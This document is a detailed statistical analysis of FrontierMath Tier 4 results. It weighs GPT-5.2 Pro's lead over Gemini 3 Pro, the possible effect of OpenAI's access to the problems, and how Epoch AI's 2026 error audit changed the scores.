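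## Was the jump from 19% to 31% more than chance, and was the comparison fair?

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved nine. Epoch AI called this "a substantial jump" but published no significance test. In October 2025, it had noted that GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was not statistically significant. A lead of six is harder to judge because the set is small (each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points) and Epoch tested the two models differently.

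### How precise is 31%?

A score on 48 problems is an estimate of something more general, the share of all problems of this kind that the model would solve. The standard error measures how much such a score would typically vary from one set of 48 problems to another. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3125 × 0.6875/48) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points, about three problems. For Gemini 3 Pro's nine problems it is 5.6 points, which Epoch AI rounds to ±6%.

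The error bars on Epoch AI's benchmark charts extend one standard error each way, so they are much narrower than 95% intervals. On such a chart, GPT-5.2 Pro's bar would run from 24.6% to 37.9% and Gemini's from 13.1% to 24.4%. The small gap between the bars doesn't prove a real difference, though a reader could easily think it does.

The simplest 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 18% to 44% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and FrontierMath is one of their examples of a small, specialized benchmark. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails for a model that solves nothing, as several did when Tier 4 came out, because the formula gives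 a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never solve such a problem.

They recommend the Wilson interval as one of the better alternatives. It includes every true success rate for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of that rate, using the standard error for that rate. The interval runs from about 20% to 45% for 15 out of 48, and from 0% to 7% for zero out of 48.

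The 95% means that if Epoch repeated the test on many new sets of 48 equally hard problems and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 20% and 45%, though people often read it that way.

Gemini's interval is 10% to 32%, which overlaps with GPT-5.2 Pro's. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a statistically significant difference between the scores, so the difference has to be tested directly.

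### Fifteen against nine

If the models had worked on separate sets of problems, the 12.5-point lead would have a standard error of 8.7 points. A version of Wilson's method for differences would then give a 95% interval from about −5 to +29 points, which includes zero.

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a random division of the 24 correct answers between the two models would be at least as uneven as 15 to 9, which gives a p-value of about 0.24. Bowyer and colleagues warn that this test produces p-values that are too high when samples are small, but an approximation less prone to this problem still gives about 0.16.

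However, both models worked on the same 48 problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. McNemar's test accounts for this by counting only the problems that one model solved and the other missed. If the models were equally good, each of those problems would be equally likely to favor either model.

Epoch did not publish the results for each problem, but its counts imply that Gemini solved zero, one or two of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed. All nine problems that Gemini solved are among the 13 that models had solved before, and GPT-5.2 Pro missed only two of those 13.

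| Problems only Gemini 3 Pro solved | Problems only GPT-5.2 Pro solved | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.109 | 0.065 |

The top row's figure is the probability that six coin tosses all land on the same side, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. That row is the least likely one if the two problems GPT-5.2 Pro missed were a random pair from the 13, because Gemini would have had only an 8% chance of missing both too. The two problems were probably harder than average, which raises that chance, but that doesn't justify assuming the most favorable row.

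The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed result. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared the exact and mid-p tests in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At the 5% threshold, the exact test gave a false alarm about 2% of the time on average, so it is stricter than the threshold implies. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. One of their examples, a study of children's airways before and after a stem cell transplant, has the same 7-to-1 split as the middle row. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p test for comparing two systems on 15 to 100 items, and the Wilson interval for a single score.

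The lead is significant in two of the three cases with mid-p values, and in one with the exact test. These figures assume that results on different problems are independent and that Epoch's corrected counts are right. They also assume that the two models were chosen before their scores were known, which isn't true here. Epoch tests many models, and the one that sets a record has often been a bit lucky. But Gemini's 19% had been a record too, so luck may have raised both scores.

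### How much do single runs vary?

The standard error reflects both which problems happen to be in the set and how well the model happens to do in one run. Someone who cares only about these 48 problems can ignore the first source of error. The best evidence on the second comes from Epoch AI's October 2025 study of repeated attempts, which used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The table shows how many problems GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent solved at least once as the number of runs increased.

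| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 101 | 99 |
| 4 | 114 | 117 |
| 8 | 123 | 130 |
| 16 | 130 | 142 |
| 32 | 134 | not run |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added fewer solved problems than the one before, and Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would level off below half the set. To check this, Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. More attempts help with problems that a model can sometimes solve, but there seem to be many others that it can't solve at all.

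The table also shows how much a single run's score varies. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a second run adds p(1 − p), on average, to the number solved at least once. The problem adds the same amount to the variance of a single run's score. GPT-5's second run added 16 problems, so the standard deviation of its score is √16, or four problems out of 290. This is 1.4 percentage points, about half the standard error that the usual formula gives.

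The only comparable figures for Tier 4 in Epoch's 2025 reports come from GPT-5 Pro's two runs. The second added two problems to the first run's six, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 problems for a single run and two for the difference between two runs. If GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro varied by similar amounts, a gap of six would be hard to explain by an unusually good or bad run. But this estimate is based on one pair of runs by a different model, so it can't replace the paired test.

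The 11 attempts at Bartosz Naskręcki's Tier 4 problem illustrate this variation. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report Naskręcki generated with the AI tool Claude Code, divides the solution into seven steps and scores each attempt out of seven. The ten failed attempts averaged 2.2 points, and the best of them got 4.5. Three ended in numerical guesses that were 6% to 7% too high, and two gave zero as the answer. Only one attempt found the final step, a symmetry that simplifies the whole calculation, and even there the model called its correct answer "our best guess". A benchmark that ran the problem only once would most likely have recorded it as unsolved.

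### Gemini 3 Pro's failed samples

Epoch AI had an unusual number of API errors when it tested Gemini 3 Pro soon after the model's release. It retried each failed problem at least ten times and marked it wrong if every attempt failed. This happened with three of the 48 Tier 4 problems, so Gemini's nine correct answers came from the 45 it could finish.

That is a success rate of 20%. At that rate, Gemini would have solved 0.6 of the three missing problems on average, with about a 49% chance of solving at least one. Solving one more would have cut the lead to five and raised the smallest possible exact p-value to 0.063. Solving all three would have raised its score to 25% and the smallest possible p-value to 0.25, but the chance of that is below 1%. These estimates may slightly overstate Gemini's chances, since harder problems probably take longer and give the connection more time to fail.

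Gemini probably lost at most one problem to the errors. The difference in treatment is still awkward, because when GPT-5.2 Pro had API trouble, Epoch moved the test to the ChatGPT website instead of marking the affected problems wrong.

### The Pro version, web search and the website

GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort is a useful comparison because Epoch tested both it and Gemini 3 Pro in the scaffold. The Decoder's March 2026 article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* lists 18.8% for GPT-5.2, which matches the reconstructed score of nine problems.

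GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied under roughly the same conditions. OpenAI led only when Epoch switched to the Pro version and to the website at the same time.

Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out how far AI has come. GPT-5.2 Pro's manual run fits the second purpose better because it shows what a ChatGPT subscriber could get from the model. It is less useful for ranking the model against Gemini.

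Results from other models suggest that the Pro version accounts for most of the six extra problems. GPT-5 Pro did no better on the website than in the scaffold. In The Decoder's March table, GPT-5.4 scored 27.1% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38.0%, or 13 problems against 18. Epoch AI's announcement of those results doesn't mention a manual run. If Epoch used the scaffold for both, GPT-5.4 Pro solved five more problems than GPT-5.4 without any help from a website.

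Web search, if it was on, may have raised the score slightly. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that no other model solved, while Epoch's 32 runs of GPT-5 produced only one such solution. Fourteen problems is 5% of Tiers 1 to 3, and 5% of Tier 4 would be two problems. ChatGPT Agent needed 16 attempts to solve all 14, so the effect in a single run should be smaller. But search could help more on Tier 4, since its problems depend on specialized literature.

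Running GPT-5.2 Pro in the scaffold and Gemini 3 Pro by hand with search would have helped to separate these effects, but Epoch's January report includes neither run. The comparison with Gemini also can't simply be repeated on the corrected problem set, because Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists no Tier 4 score for Gemini 3 Pro on that set.

### The four new problems

The claim that GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems no model had solved before depends much less on how Epoch tested Gemini than the jump from 19% to 31% does. A problem counts as solved once any model has solved it, even if later attempts fail, so repeated attempts can raise the total quickly. A model with a 1-in-11 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 61% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 32.

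Epoch AI later ran GPT-5.4 (xhigh) ten more times, and those runs together solved 38% of Tier 4, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro in one run. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved its four previously unsolved problems in a single reported run. Lucky guessing is a very poor explanation. If a guesser had a 1% chance on each of the 35 previously unsolved problems, the most that FrontierMath's rules allow, the probability of getting four or more right would be less than 1 in 2,000.

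Search alone isn't a good explanation either, because GPT-5 Pro, Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy all had search in October and solved none of the four. Some earlier models might have solved one with more attempts, and Gemini might have if it hadn't hit API errors. GPT-5.2 Pro might not solve all four again, but it found four correct answers that no model had found in any of Epoch's earlier runs.

GPT-5.2 Pro was probably the stronger system as Epoch tested it, but the size of its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is much less certain. The 12-point gap also reflects some luck, Gemini's failed samples and any advantage the website gave.

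## Did OpenAI's access to the problems help its model?

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 private Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI has (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%). Memorized answers therefore can't explain the record, but OpenAI's access could still have helped in smaller or less direct ways.

### What OpenAI owns and what it can see

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, gives the terms of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns all of them, including those whose solutions it doesn't have. It then commissioned a harder set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, including Google and Anthropic.

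In March 2026 Epoch AI listed exactly what OpenAI has:

| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions for the held-out problems in Tier 4, whereas it has the questions for the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and lacks only their solutions.

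This protection has a gap because Epoch has to send every question to OpenAI's servers to test an OpenAI model, and it had done this with several models before January 2026. OpenAI could in principle have collected the held-out questions and paid mathematicians to solve them. When Epoch tested Google's Deep Think by hand, it set the Gemini app not to store the conversations or use them for training. It didn't say whether it did the same for the ChatGPT run. There is no evidence that OpenAI collected any questions, and doing so would have risked a scandal over just 20 problems.

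### How the funding became public

The first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. About seven hours before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, Epoch AI posted a new version that thanked OpenAI for its support. OpenAI said in the announcement that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored 2%.

In January 2025 a contractor on the project posted a complaint on the online forum LessWrong, titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements. To prevent leaks, they were also told not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. The contractor believed that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

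Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. When Fortune (2025) covered the dispute on 21 January, OpenAI had not yet answered Fortune's question about how it had used its access.

In its official clarification, Epoch also conceded that its contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that many of them never heard this. It corrected Besiroglu's description of the held-out set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", since OpenAI was going to receive the questions without the solutions.

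The set wasn't finished either. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch had not verified o3's 25% score and couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI didn't have. He personally thought the score was legitimate.

### The critics' case and the replies

Part of the complaint was about contributors' consent, which no test result can settle. Some contributors would probably have refused to work on a project for OpenAI, and others might have asked for more money. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* puts the pay at roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, and people often accept less from a nonprofit than from a large company.

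On a forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean, Rute (2025) agreed that Epoch had made "a huge mistake" but thought the criticism was too harsh. Older benchmarks were public, so any company could train on them, and many contained errors. FrontierMath was still an improvement on those benchmarks, though Epoch had promised its contributors more than that.

The critics also worried that OpenAI might train on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to, and several readers told him to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble checking it and developers sometimes train on data without noticing.

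A subtler worry was that OpenAI could use the problems to guide its research without training on them. A company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can test small or half-finished models and keep only the changes that raise the score, a practice researchers call hill-climbing. If only Epoch could run the test, OpenAI would get one score per finished model, which is much less useful for deciding what to try next.

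OpenAI's Nat McAleese also denied this, saying that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The denial was plausible because work on the problems had started only around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use them before it announced o3 in December. But McAleese's statement didn't cover GPT-5.2, and Tier 4 came out five months before that model, so the timing is much weaker evidence that OpenAI didn't use the problems to develop it.

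### Why Epoch AI's scores for o3 were lower

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3. It scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* presented the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely. The smaller o3-mini had also scored higher in OpenAI's test (32%, with a Python tool) than in Epoch's (11%).

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or let the models compute for longer. The problem sets also differed, with 180 problems in OpenAI's tests and 290 in Epoch's, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap in scores. o3-mini solved about 58 problems in OpenAI's test (32% of 180) and about 32 in Epoch's (11% of 290). If Epoch's set contained all of OpenAI's, the model failed some problems in Epoch's test that it solved in OpenAI's.

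The released o3 was also a different model from the one demonstrated in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released version to be cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

These gaps look more like an effect of computing time than of memorization. Recalling an answer takes very little computation, so a model that had memorized the solutions should have kept most of its score in Epoch's scaffold. Glazer had seen the reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run, which was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch and correct its own mistakes. It is fair to complain that the public still couldn't get the performance OpenAI had advertised, but that is a separate issue from over-fitting.

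### The January 2026 comparison

If GPT-5.2 Pro had memorized solutions to the problems OpenAI has, it should have done better on those 28 than on the held-out 20. It did much worse on the 28, and Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting".

Fisher's exact test shows how unusual the split is. Suppose someone picked the 20 held-out problems at random, without knowing which ones the model would solve. On average, 6.25 of the 15 solved problems would land in the held-out set. The probability that exactly k of them do is

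P(k) = C(20, k) × C(28, 15 − k) / C(48, 15)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 10 this is 1.7%. Adding the chances of 11 or more gives 2.0%. The usual two-sided test also counts the results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely, which here means two or fewer. That brings the p-value to 0.027.

In a two-sided test, GPT-5.2 Pro did significantly better (p < 0.05) on the held-out problems, which OpenAI did not have. A one-sided test for over-fitting gives a p-value above 0.99. Having the solutions should not make a model worse at a problem, so the two-sided result is weak evidence about GPT-5.2 Pro. Either chance produced an unusual split or the held-out problems are easier for AI models.

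Regardless of how hard each set is, GPT-5.2 Pro can have recalled the answers to at most five problems, because it missed 23 of the 28 that OpenAI has. Without those five, its ten solutions to held-out problems would have given it a score of 21% (10 out of 48). That would still have been the highest score, because Gemini 3 Pro solved nine problems in the whole set.

This supports the record better than it supports the claim about four newly solved problems. Epoch didn't report how many of the four were held out, and all of them could be among the five that OpenAI had. GPT-5.2 Pro probably solved at least one without relying on memory, because it also solved a harder version that Joel Hass proposed after the test, and OpenAI can't have had that solution in advance.

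### Are OpenAI's 28 problems harder?

Epoch AI doesn't explain in its reports on GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro how it chose the 20 held-out problems. If it held back the last ones it received, for example, they could differ from the rest in field or difficulty. Even a random choice can produce uneven sets when there are only 48 problems.

All three models did better on the held-out set. The table uses figures from Epoch AI for GPT-5 Pro and from the January and March reports for the others. The p-values come from Fisher's test.

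| Model | Solved of OpenAI's 28 | Solved of the held-out 20 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 0.07 |

Models tend to solve the same problems, so these three results aren't independent confirmations. If the held-out set happens to contain several problems that suit AI models, each new model will show the same gap. Still, the repeats make it unlikely that the January gap was due to a lucky run.

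Errors in the problems might explain some of the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro's success rates on the two sets. A model usually gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer on file is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, and those 19 may not have been spread evenly between the sets. But even if no model could get credit for a faulty problem, about 18 of the 19 would have to be among OpenAI's 28 to explain the whole gap.

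The best way to measure the difference in difficulty would be to look at models from companies that never had the problems. If a Google model had solved 50% of the held-out set but only 5% of the other 28 problems, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on those 28 would look suspiciously high, even though it is far below 50%. If the Google model had instead solved 18% of the 28, matching GPT-5.2 Pro on both sets, there would be no sign of an advantage.

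Epoch has the data for this comparison but did not include it in these reports. Its totals imply only that between two and nine of the nine problems Gemini 3 Pro solved were held out, a range consistent with almost any conclusion.

### Tiers 1 to 3 point the other way

GPT-5.4 Pro showed the opposite pattern on the easier tiers. It solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the held-out ones, a gap in the direction one would expect from over-fitting.

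Epoch noted that the difference was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to about 123 of 237 problems and 22 of 53, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.2. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the data are consistent with either no advantage or quite a large one. As in Tier 4, the two sets might also differ in difficulty.

Epoch wrote in 2025 that it had found no significant difference for any OpenAI model. That is mildly reassuring for Tiers 1 to 3, but a comparison with only 53 held-out problems could easily miss a moderate advantage.

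The Tier 4 comparison is even weaker. If a model solved six of the 20 held-out problems, it would have to solve at least 17 of the other 28 for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. At the same success rate, it would solve eight or nine. An advantage of three or four problems, which is large for this benchmark, would usually not be statistically significant.

### Help that would raise both scores

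The comparison can only detect help that is specific to the 28 problems. If OpenAI used them to find better ways to train models in mathematics, GPT-5.2 Pro would have improved on the held-out problems too.

Hill-climbing could have both effects. When researchers choose between two versions of a model by their scores on the 28 problems, they sometimes pick the one that was merely lucky, which raises the score on those problems only. At other times they pick the version that is better at mathematics, which also raises the held-out score. Most people would call the second effect progress, but Google can't use the same problems to achieve it.

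Practice on similar problems could have the same effect. *First Proof* (2026), a rival set of research questions that require proofs, notes that FrontierMath's answer format suits reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the reasoning that led to correct ones is strengthened. OpenAI could commission thousands of new problems in the FrontierMath style without breaking its promise about the originals. The writers could use the 28 problems and solutions OpenAI has as examples.

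Other companies could also train for FrontierMath using the 12 public samples, and all of them have a reason to, because a high score helps advertise a model. OpenAI, for example, featured FrontierMath scores when it presented GPT-5.2 as a tool for scientists. The private examples might make such training more efficient, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company used them this way or how much they would help.

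### How companies without access did

Results from other developers give a rough idea of how much the access could matter. GPT-5.2 (xhigh) and Gemini 3 Pro seem to have tied on Tier 4 in January 2026. They were also close on Tiers 1 to 3, where GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% in OpenAI's own test and Gemini scored 38% in Epoch's. If the access gave OpenAI's model a large general advantage, Google's model must have been much better in some other way to match it.

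In October 2025 Epoch AI also looked at which problems different models solved in Tiers 1 to 3. It sorted its test runs into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems that any model had solved, 140 were solved in at least two groups, and Epoch inferred that models from different developers have similar strengths. This overlap is weaker evidence against over-fitting than it seems, because three of the six groups contained only OpenAI models, so a problem that only OpenAI's models could solve might still be solved in two or three groups.

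ChatGPT Agent was the only model to solve 14 of the other 25 problems, which Epoch attributed to web search. OpenAI's access to the problems is another possible explanation, and Epoch could check it by counting how many of the 14 were held out.

A clearer case came in May 2026, when Epoch tested a Google system on version 1 of Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them during the test. The system ran without the token limit in Epoch's scaffold, so its score isn't directly comparable with most others. But it shows that, four months after the record, a company could beat GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 15 without the access to the problems that OpenAI had.

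By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's models were close behind OpenAI's, according to He. By then both companies' scores were around 90% or higher, so any advantage from OpenAI's access to the problems would have been hard to see.

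## What did the 2026 error audit do to the result?

The audit raised GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 score from 31% to about 46%. Epoch AI found errors in 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, corrected 12 and removed seven. Before the audit, a model that correctly solved a faulty problem would usually have received no credit. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro probably solved about half of the problems for which it had a fair chance of getting credit.

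### From one error in 20 to two in five

Epoch had checked the problems before. In November 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. They compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled images. Epoch's estimate for the original release was slightly higher, at 7%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that by October 2025 the known uncorrected errors affected 2% of the problems. To be safe, Epoch assumed 10% when it estimated how many problems models could solve.

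There had been signs that reviewers were missing errors. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* called the first public sample problem, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, nonsense as stated, and the problem's author agreed that one formula made no sense. The problem was public, yet apparently nobody had reported the mistake before, and the private problems had far fewer readers. Epoch then found two faulty Tier 4 problems during the GPT-5.2 Pro test.

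On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The counts below come from Epoch's changelog, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | All |
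|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final share, 42%, is higher than the share flagged in May, so the second month of work did more than remove false alarms. Either Epoch found more errors, or the 42% includes some non-fatal ones.

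The 2024 estimate was so low that the second reviewers must have missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. If 42% of the problems were faulty and reviewers caught every error, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem in a sample of 20 would be less than 1 in 3,000, and even smaller in a larger sample, so an unlucky sample can't explain the estimate. It isn't very surprising that reviewers missed errors, because thoroughly checking a problem that takes a specialist days or weeks to solve can take nearly as long as solving it.

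Some coverage confused the two estimates. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Epoch considers the 42% error rate comparable to ImageNet's. Epoch made that comparison in 2024, about the estimated error rate of 1 in 20.

### How Epoch AI found the errors

Epoch's May notice doesn't name the models it used in the audit, but the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 does in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). According to the article, OpenAI noticed during its own testing that FrontierMath contained more errors than expected. Epoch then started an independent audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 looked for doubtful points and mathematicians went through the results problem by problem.

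OpenAI was well placed to notice errors in the answers on file. It has the solutions to most of the private problems, while other developers had none, so it could compare them with its models' answers. When a strong model repeatedly gives the same long answer and the answer on file is different, that is a reason to check the file.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since corrections were likely to raise its scores. But it couldn't have found errors in the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems this way, so Epoch had to audit those itself. Epoch's log of changes doesn't show how many of the 19 faulty problems were held out.

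### Small errors and exact answers

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". They can occur in the problem statement, the answer on file, or the program that checks the model's answer. A statement may be ambiguous, or it may ask a slightly different question from the one the author solved. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, abvx lists lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct mathematics copied wrongly into the checking code. This humorous newsletter piece gives no source for the list, but these are common mistakes in any long calculation.

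In the domino puzzle described earlier, an author could make such a slip by starting the count one place too early and entering 354,224,848,179,261,915,075, the answer for a strip 99 squares long instead of 100. The method would be right and the written solution might look flawless, but the grading program would reject every correct answer.

A reader could fix this kind of mistake in a research paper in a minute, and many papers contain mistakes of roughly this size. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports on 656 mathematics preprints posted before August 2026, which Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich sorted by the counterexamples found in them. About 30% had an error with a simple repair, and another 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. A further 28% had only a gap in the literal wording where the intention was clear. By this standard, an error rate of around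 40% in unpublished problems is not extraordinary for professional mathematicians. FrontierMath has no tolerance for small errors because the rule that makes its answers hard to guess also requires them to match exactly.

### The ceiling on version 1 scores

Suppose a share *f* of the problems is faulty. A model solves a share *s* of the sound problems and gets credit for a share *c* of the faulty ones anyway. Its score is then

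(1 − f) × s + f × c

The private set shrank from 48 problems to 41, so all seven removed problems were private. If the 12 corrected problems were private too, *f* is 19/48, or about 40%. A perfect solver (*s* = 1) that never gets credit for a faulty problem (*c* = 0) would then score 29/48, or about 60%. If the corrected problems included both public samples, it would score 31/48, or about 65%.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers are 31% of all 48 problems but 52% of the 29 sound ones. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 31 that no model had solved, only 12 of those 31 were sound. One author thought that models failed on his problem because they didn't prove a plausible assumption. His explanation depends on his own answer being right, and the published record doesn't show whether his problem was one of the 19.

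Google's AI co-mathematician came even closer to the limit in May 2026, solving 23 problems. If the errors had stayed, the best scores on version 1 would soon have leveled off around 60%, and people could easily have concluded that the remaining problems were too hard for AI.

Something like this may already have happened with Tiers 1 to 3. Some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed to solve in 100 extra attempts each may have had wrong answers on file.

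The limit isn't absolute, however. The audit left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged, or 57%. By October 2025, models had already received credit for 165 of the 290 private ones, also 57%. A fair number of those 165 were probably faulty, because otherwise the models would have solved nearly every sound problem in these tiers, and the same models still failed on most of the sound problems in Tier 4. A model can get credit for a faulty problem if it reads an ambiguous question the way the author intended, or if it makes the same mistake as the author.

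### GPT-5.2 Pro on version 2

Websites that republish Epoch's data list GPT-5.2 Pro at 46% on version 2 (19 of the 41 private problems) and GPT-5.2 (xhigh) at 32% (13 of 41). These figures are second-hand, but both correspond to whole numbers of problems. The 95% Wilson interval for 19 out of 41 is about 32% to 61%, compared with 20% to 45% for the original score.

Two changes raised the score. If GPT-5.2 Pro had originally solved none of the seven removed problems, removing them raised its score from 31% (15 of 48) to 37% (15 of 41). The four extra correct answers account for the rest of the increase. Digital Applied argues that rising scores are a sign that correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer keys. This is true of some problems, as the regraded Tier 4 problem in January showed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Removing unsolved problems also raises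 a score, and a model may solve a problem for the first time once its question is corrected.

The table below compares scores on the two versions. The version 2 score for GPT-5.4 Pro comes from the website DataLearner. Both scores for GPT-5.5 and for the co-mathematician come from Digital Applied, which took the version 2 figures from LM Council, another secondary leaderboard. The third column predicts the version 2 score by dividing the number of problems solved on version 1 by 29, assuming that faulty problems earned no credit and that the corrected ones are as hard as the rest.

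| Model or system | Version 1 | Predicted for version 2 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 9 of 48 (19%) | 31% | 13 of 41 (32%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 (31%) | 52% | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 (38%) | 62% | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 79% | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 59% | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

The prediction is within six percentage points for every entry except GPT-5.5. It is a little too high for GPT-5.2 Pro. The model may have received credit for one or two faulty problems in January, or it may have done worse than average on the corrected ones.

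The audit has much less effect on GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. Faulty problems that both models missed never counted in McNemar's test. Corrections could still have turned some of those misses into correct answers for one model, but Epoch lists no Tier 4 score for Gemini 3 Pro on version 2. The nearest substitute is GPT-5.2 (xhigh), which seems to have tied with Gemini on version 1. GPT-5.2 Pro led it by six problems both before and after the audit. That doesn't show how Gemini would have done, since two models with equal scores can perform differently on the 12 corrected problems.

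Scores from different versions should be labeled when they appear on the same chart. When Epoch AI released the corrected set, it reported a version 2 score of 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is a gain of 42 points over GPT-5.2 Pro's version 2 score in less than five months. Using GPT-5.2 Pro's old score of 31% instead would inflate the gain to 57 points.

### Why GPT-5.5 gained so much

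GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled, from 35% to 72.5%. The second figure is exactly 29 out of 40 and doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 41, so one problem probably went unscored.

Digital Applied attributes most of the increase to the corrected problem set. But version 2 contains only 12 corrected problems, and GPT-5.5's total rose by 12. For the corrections to account for the whole rise, GPT-5.5 would have had to keep credit for its original 17, solve all 12 corrected problems, and solve none of the sound problems it had missed before. It would then have solved 59% of the uncorrected problems. If the corrected problems were no easier for it than those, its chance of solving all 12 would be about 1 in 600.

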